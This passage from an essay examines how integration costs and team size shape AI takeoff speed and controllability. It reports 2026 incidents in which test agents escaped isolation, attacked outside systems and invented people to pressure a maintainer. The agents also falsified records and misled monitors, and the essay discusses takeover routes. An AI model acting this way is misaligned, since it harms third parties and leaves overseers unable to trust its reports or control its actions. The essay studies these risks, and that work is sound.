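An AI would find some of this harder. Morris's program ran on the ordinary research computers of its day, but a leading model needs data-centre chips, so most of the machines it reached couldn't run a copy. It might control them from a distance, but then shutting down the data centre would stop the whole thing. An AI would also have an advantage, because it could look for new flaws, while Morris's program could exploit only the ones he had programmed it to use and could no longer spread once people had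 repaired them.

Self-copying programs don't have to be clever to cause trouble. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compared robots that could reproduce cheaply to the rabbits that overran Australia. He thought superintelligence would probably make such robots less of a threat, because a superintelligent device would be harder to build. He advised against building self-copying machines at all.

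### Strangers who copy it and connect it

OpenClaw is a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer or a rented one, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can use the user's files, email, calendar and online accounts. The developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025.

Willison (2026) noted that less than three months after the first entry in its public code, OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 "stars", which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like as bookmarks. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (separate copies of the code that other people can change), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Stars don't measure use. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimated more than two million monthly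 users from web traffic and downloads, which is a better measure but still rough.

Strangers made most of OpenClaw's connections, largely by writing "skills", which are plain-language instructions, sometimes with a script attached, that tell the agent how to use a tool. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of skills in OpenClaw's public registry rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, or by about 350 a day. Many contributors weren't programmers. GitHub quotes a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) as saying that a good proportion of the accepted first-time changes came from people who had a problem to solve and used an AI agent to write the code. Another maintainer joined after looking for a way to connect OpenClaw to Microsoft Teams.

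Agents can make some of the connections themselves. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the registry's second most downloaded skill lets an agent search for other skills and install them as needed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw agents can also change their own code.

Building a skill usually takes far less work than building a reliable connection to a firm's ledger, so these numbers don't contradict Constantin's experience at Palantir. Downloads are also concentrated, with the top tenth of skills receiving 47% of them. But people who want help with their own email will accept a connection that an auditor would reject, and will supply the password without a meeting. Much of what makes integration expensive for a company disappears when users take the risk themselves.

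*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Oasis that a malicious web page could take over an agent while its owner was browsing. It also cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Xiong and Zhang found signs that 85% of the skills they could read involved privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords. A useful assistant needs such access, so this isn't evidence of bad intent. But 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that anyone had looked at them.

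Here, more connections mostly didn't mean more people watching, though they should have. Automatic scanners were a poor substitute. The registry's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. In a small sample, the best scanner flagged about 61% of the skills that human reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%.

Several groups could try to correct OpenClaw if something went badly wrong, but each has limited control. Its maintainers can repair the main version, but they have been struggling with thousands of proposed changes, users complain when they tighten the restrictions, and the owners of forks can ignore the repairs. Deleting a skill from the registry doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. An AI company could refuse to serve OpenClaw users, but the program works with models from several companies and with models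 on the user's own machine. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes it as one of a family of similar agents, so people who lost it could move to another.

One person started OpenClaw, but after a few months nobody could control it as a whole by the definition used here, because nobody could reliably correct it or switch it off. Any owner can still delete their own copy, and the copies have no common aim. The software also depends on language models that large companies trained, so it is an example of a small team spreading an AI agent, not building an AGI. Enthusiasm later faded, with new listings peaking in March and monthly changes to the main code falling by more than half between May and June. But the old skills and the permissions people had given them were still there in the summer.

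### When switching it off costs too much

Davis thought it "not really all that difficult" to design an AI that can't stop people from turning it off. He allowed two exceptions. Somebody might deliberately build a machine that nobody can turn off, or people might put an AI where turning it off is very expensive. His example was an AI controlling a power grid that won't work without it.

An AI needn't be hostile or clever to become hard to control. Like one that runs a card payment network, it only needs to have done its job well for so long that nobody else can do it. Slow integration isn't reassuring here, because people become more dependent over time. Suppose a hospital hands its scheduling over to an AI in one month. If the AI misbehaves in the second month, the staff who used to do the scheduling still work there and remember how. Ten years later they have retired, the hospital has sold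 their offices, and its suppliers have arranged their own systems around the AI's.

A manager who suspects that something is wrong should switch the AI off if:

chance of a serious fault × damage it would do > cost of switching off

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fault would do $10 million of damage, and that switching the AI off costs $50,000 in the first year and $2 million in the tenth. The manager should switch it off in the first year if the chance of a fault is above 0.5%, but in the tenth only if it is above 20%. If a warning led the manager to put the chance at 5%, it would be sensible to switch the AI off in the first year and to ignore the warning in the tenth.

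This problem is worse for the public when many organisations use the same model. One hospital can send its patients elsewhere for a week, but if a regulator orders 500 hospitals to stop using the model on the same day, their patients will have nowhere else to go.

A hospital can avoid this by keeping a few people in practice at the old procedure, or by paying for a second system that can take over. Slow integration gives the hospital time to arrange such a backup and regulators time to require one. But a backup costs money every year and is useful only when something goes wrong, so a firm with cheaper rivals will be tempted to drop it. Whether gradual adoption makes AI easier or harder to control depends a good deal on whether people keep paying for backups.

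The integration argument is strongest where an AI becomes hard to control because people depend on it. An AI can't become indispensable to the power grid until engineers have connected it to the grid. High integration costs would delay that by years, and everyone involved would know it was happening.

### Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents entered, or tried to enter, real systems that nobody had connected them to. All the known cases below happened during security tests, in which the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards and asked the models to break into something.

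The largest incident began at OpenAI in July. The company had meant to keep its agents off the internet and apart from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators included Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt. They concluded that the agents, stuck on tasks that were often impossible, mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Together, the agents did things that none could have done alone, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

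The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They gained nothing from it because they had misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators thought it might be the last warning shot we get.

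In September Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the task. It believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

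The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access open during the tests. Its *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

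In AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation to investigate why the model had behaved like this. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

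These incidents seriously weaken the idea that a need for permission will keep an AI contained. Nobody at Hugging Face considered whether to give OpenAI's agents an account. In each case, the AI needed only one way onto the internet to start with, and it got the rest of what it needed from other people's systems. The incidents also happened during testing, and Byrnes expects a superintelligence to get loose at that stage, before any deployment.

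They are poor evidence, however, that a few developers could build an AI that becomes hard to control. Large companies had built the models, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack. A small team couldn't have paid for that. This may soon change, since OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

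Breaking into a company's computers also isn't enough to run its factories, which would still take unwritten knowledge like the foreman's.

People found these incidents, stopped the agents and investigated, which is some comfort. The agents were running on the testers' own computers or rented ones, so the testers could end the runs. UK AISI did so within an hour of its first alert. But we only know about incidents that somebody noticed, and noticing took a while. AISI's agents had been active for three days by then. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. An OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about them. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which it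 found only in August.

The agents in these tests were trying to pass them, but an AI trying to put itself beyond human control would have had between three days and seven months to do so. Some of the evidence might also have misled the people checking it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, and one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

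### Whether intelligence is enough

Davis doubted that getting into systems, or being clever in general, would give an AI much power. He thought writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom believed that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He pointed out that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius who arrived from 2019, however much the genius knew.

The interviewer, Robert Long, answered with an argument that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made in reply to Davis's earlier review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bensinger argued that a person who went back a thousand years with whatever modern knowledge and technology they wanted could "conceivably achieve dominant levels of wealth and power". Long paraphrased this from memory and left out the technology, which a note to the AI Impacts transcript corrects. The omission matters a lot because a visitor with antibiotics and a radio has an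 advantage that thousands of other people built, which is closer to Hanson's account of human power than to Yudkowsky's.

Neither story fits an AI very well. The genius in the village has one visible body and nothing to work with. An AI of 2026 may have many copies, and it doesn't have to bring any technology with it, because the world is already full of networked computers that accept commands from anyone with the right password.

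Davis's view of common sense has held up less well. He expected an AI with human-like understanding to realise by itself that some things are not worth doing for the sake of a task. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, the model could often tell that its actions would hurt real people and carried on anyway. Davis also said in 2019 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years, and put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of our major problems in the next two centuries below 1%. Both forecasts now look much too confident. He was right, though, to expect a lot of trouble from AIs that do the wrong thing through bad design rather than malice, which fairly describes all the 2026 incidents.

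His doubt about power still has some merit. The agent in UK AISI's test could invent as many people as it liked, but it needed one particular maintainer to approve its code and couldn't get that approval. AISI did not find this very reassuring, because it judged that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on somebody being careful.

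## What integration costs imply for the speed of takeoff

The agent in UK AISI's test failed because it needed a stranger to approve its code. An AI that works on its own developer's next model rarely needs a stranger's cooperation. It has to read and change the company's code, start jobs on the computing cluster and read the results of experiments. The company owns all of these, so a manager can grant access in an afternoon. Most results are numbers, and a bad experiment wastes computing time but doesn't lose a customer. The billing AI, by contrast, has to deal with the sales staff, an auditor and every customer's purchasing website.

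A developer can therefore automate much of its research through internal deployment while most firms are still deciding which employees get access to AI. High integration costs slow that research only where it needs something from the wider economy, such as money, chips or experience. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three beliefs that often go together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. High integration costs are mainly a reason to doubt the third belief.

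### A company that automates itself first

The scenario *AI 2027* describes this month by month. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains models to be good at AI research and uses them on its own work first. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster with their help than people could manage alone. In January 2027, a new model that OpenBrain doesn't release, Agent-2, triples the normal pace. By March, the next model gives the company the equivalent of 50,000 excellent programmers, each working 30 times faster than a human. By September, its successor makes about a year's worth of progress every week.

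The public gets a smaller, cheaper model in July. By then, new programmers can hardly find work, but consultants who help businesses integrate AI are in great demand. In October, the public learns from a leaked memo what OpenBrain has been running internally. The capability takeoff is nearly over while firms are still paying people to integrate the previous product.

AI 2027 is a scenario and isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it doesn't assume that more programmers mean proportionally faster progress. Its 50,000 programmers of March 2027 only quadruple the normal pace of research, largely because coding is no longer the bottleneck.

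### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule behind that disappointing result. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit, however fast the AI is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
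| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | none |

If AI did 90% of the work, doing that share 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, because the remaining tenth of the work would take up nearly all the time.

Amdahl's law implies an abrupt speed-up as the last of the work is automated, though people usually cite it as a reason to expect slow change. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people do, and that share rises by ten percentage points a year. The overall speed-up goes from 4.8 to 9.2 as the share rises from 80% to 90%, and then from 9.2 to 100 in the final year. Someone who had watched the first nine years would have had little reason to expect such a large jump in the tenth.

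Much of the delay in AI research comes from waiting for experiments. If a project takes ten weeks of thinking and coding and ten weeks of computing, an AI that does the thinking and coding 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 weeks to just over ten. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to code. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a team's output of code only up to a limit. A company whose output of useful code grows beyond that limit must have sped up the other work too.

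This calculation assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before. With a hundred times as much thinking, they might choose better ones, or learn the same thing from smaller models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Here a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 12.6 times faster, compared with twice as fast under Amdahl's law. Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate for very large increases, because no company has ever increased its labour a hundredfold while keeping the same number of chips.

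Industries with physical steps have less room for such tricks. Suppose a new factory takes 36 months, six for design and paperwork and 30 for building it and installing and testing the machines. An AI that does the desk work 100 times faster saves nearly six months, so the whole project goes only 1.2 times faster. Amdahl's law doesn't limit how many projects can run at once, though. A country with enough money and builders could start 50 factories in the same month and finish them all together, but they would still take two and a half years.

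Laboratory science can run into the same limit. If AI helps a biologist think of hypotheses faster than anyone can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck. The biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, while an AI researcher can often test an idea overnight on the company's cluster.

### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published, combines the faster research with the limits on it. It measures progress by "effective compute", the computing used to train the largest model, adjusted for better algorithms:

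effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was 10,000 times more, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Even AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if everyone used it wherever it was profitable.

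If people used AI only for demonstrations, human effort would raise effective compute about threefold a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of research and of other work shortens it to five. Davidson also ran the model many times with different inputs, partly to allow for research being easier to automate than other work. The median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over 12 years.

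The automation of AI research starts earlier in these runs and takes longer. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for research on software and hardware, because AI has often automated most of that research before it can do 20% of work in general. One would expect this if research needs fewer interfaces.

The model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for this delay and for possible sudden jumps. His median stayed at three years, but the upper end of his range (the 90th percentile) rose from 12.5 years to 20 and the lower end fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The three-year figure is therefore a forecast of what AI could do after at most a year of adjustment, not of what firms will actually have let it do.

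In Davidson's framework, integration costs could still slow AI progress by reducing the money available for training. In the simulation, the economy grows as AI automates more work, so more can be spent on training. If firms can't put AI to use, that money arrives later, unless investors provide it in advance.

Davidson's later work depends less on the wider economy. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he considers what happens if AI takes over AI research and improves through software alone. He estimates about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. An AI company could do this with the chips it already had, without new factories or customers.

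### If AI has to learn from the wider economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, former researchers at Epoch AI, think this gives research too large a role. They argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research accounts for a smaller share of economic growth than people tend to assume, and that much of the rest comes from investment and ordinary work. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing all kinds of jobs.

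They also doubted that AI would automate research long before other work. A researcher has to plan long projects, notice when something has gone wrong, work with colleagues and often handle equipment. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs, and it would probably have learned many of the skills by doing those jobs. On this view, integration costs slow both kinds of takeoff, because the laboratory needs money and experience from the rest of the economy and so can't get far ahead of the firms that use its models.

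The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts part of this. He has argued for the past year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But he no longer thinks AI needs those abilities before it can automate AI research, where a developer can often check by computer whether an idea worked.

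Erdil and Barnett's point about skills seems stronger for biology or engineering than for AI research, which uses hardly any equipment apart from computers. It could still apply to the least measurable part of AI research, such as deciding which problems deserve a year of work. If AI is slow to learn that, Amdahl's law applies, and the tenth of the work that still needs human judgement would take nearly all the time.

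### What the companies' own records show

The best evidence on internal deployment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying unreleased models, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

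The size of the acceleration is much less certain. The central estimate is a doubling, but estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the central estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Erdil and Barnett would expect AI to improve without wide experience. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

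Still, this acceleration didn't depend on the rest of the economy integrating AI, and outsiders could easily have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Even Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts actual progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

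If AI has really doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers need to get four to nine times as much done.
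3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of that, keeping up the new pace might take about ten times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, not like hiring nine more people per researcher, who would get in each other's way. If the gain keeps growing as models improve, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

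Tadepalli objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips for experiments, and calculates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, while ten times both the labour and the research computing makes it ten times faster. If Tadepalli is right, AI research does depend on other companies for one expensive input, chips. Governments could then slow the capability takeoff by limiting research computing.

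Controlled experiments are only beginning. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a big difference, but it comes from a small pilot on one very measurable task, and the hours exclude time spent waiting for the computer.

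OpenAI's records seem to show a more dramatic speedup. The company published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

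A less alarming explanation may account for much of the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indices of capability show no matching break. One hypothesis from METR researchers is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast.

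### Factories and robots

However fast AI labs move, an AI would need machines to do physical work before it could manage without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

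Once there is a working prototype of a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He doesn't think anyone has that prototype yet, because robots' hands are clumsy and their parts wear out. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and the company that makes them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, in which case smarter AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

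How long this takes depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output each year. They would have made 10 million in about ten years, 100 million in a little over 13 and a billion in under 17. At that rate, Cotra's ten years would be enough if an AI needed only 10 million robots.

Lee also worries about repairs, citing a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. Durability greatly affects the cost, but it affects the timing less than one might think. If every robot lasted exactly a year, the dates above would slip by only about one year, because at that growth rate half of all robots are always less than a year old. Unrepairable robots that lasted a week would delay the dates by nearly seven years.

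Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those workers do. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be there when, say, a machine jams at a mine in Chile, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that with millions of robots, thousands of people might be enough. The number of people needed matters for control because an AI that depends on tens of millions of them couldn't keep running the society if many refused.

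Cotra can also imagine a route that doesn't rely on robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work until it produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might need a different kind of technology and take decades to develop. They disagree about whether a much smarter mind could find a way with fewer steps, and Amdahl's law can't settle that because it only covers how long the known steps take.

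### The range of forecasts

Some of the fastest forecasts now come from people known for expecting gradual progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Small steps can still add up to a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

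In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Erdil remains one of the more cautious forecasters. In late November, Patel hosted a discussion between him and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Both thought the difference was fairly small and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

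Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. That is more than ten years after the explosion he gives a one in five chance, but much sooner than he used to expect. In an earlier podcast with Barnett, Erdil thought AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

These dates can't be compared directly because they refer to different events. Christiano's and Kokotajlo's dates are for when AI reaches a level of ability, which a company could achieve through internal deployment. Full automation requires AI to work in every hospital and factory, and Cotra and Lee's milestone requires it to do so without humans. People generally expect events that require more interfaces to happen later.

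### Four combinations

The table below shows the four ways team size and integration costs can combine. "Few developers" can mean a team in a basement or a small group inside a large company, provided that hardly anyone else knows how advanced its system is. Integration costs are low if AI does most of the integration work itself and people quickly give it access. Any of the warnings could be shorter if the AI breaks into other people's systems instead of waiting for people to connect it.

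| | Cheap integration | Costly integration |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | A local takeoff, with ability and impact rising together over weeks or months. Outsiders may get no warning until the AI is already at work in many places. | A local capability takeoff inside one project, with the impact takeoff years behind. Outsiders get little warning of the ability, but years of warning before the economy depends on it. |
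| Many developers | A fast takeoff spread across several companies, with impact soon after ability. Rival products and heavy investment give warning of the ability, but institutions may have only months to adapt. | Ability may still rise quickly inside the big companies, while impact spreads over a decade or more. This gives the longest warning, although people may waste it if they come to depend on AI without keeping backups. |
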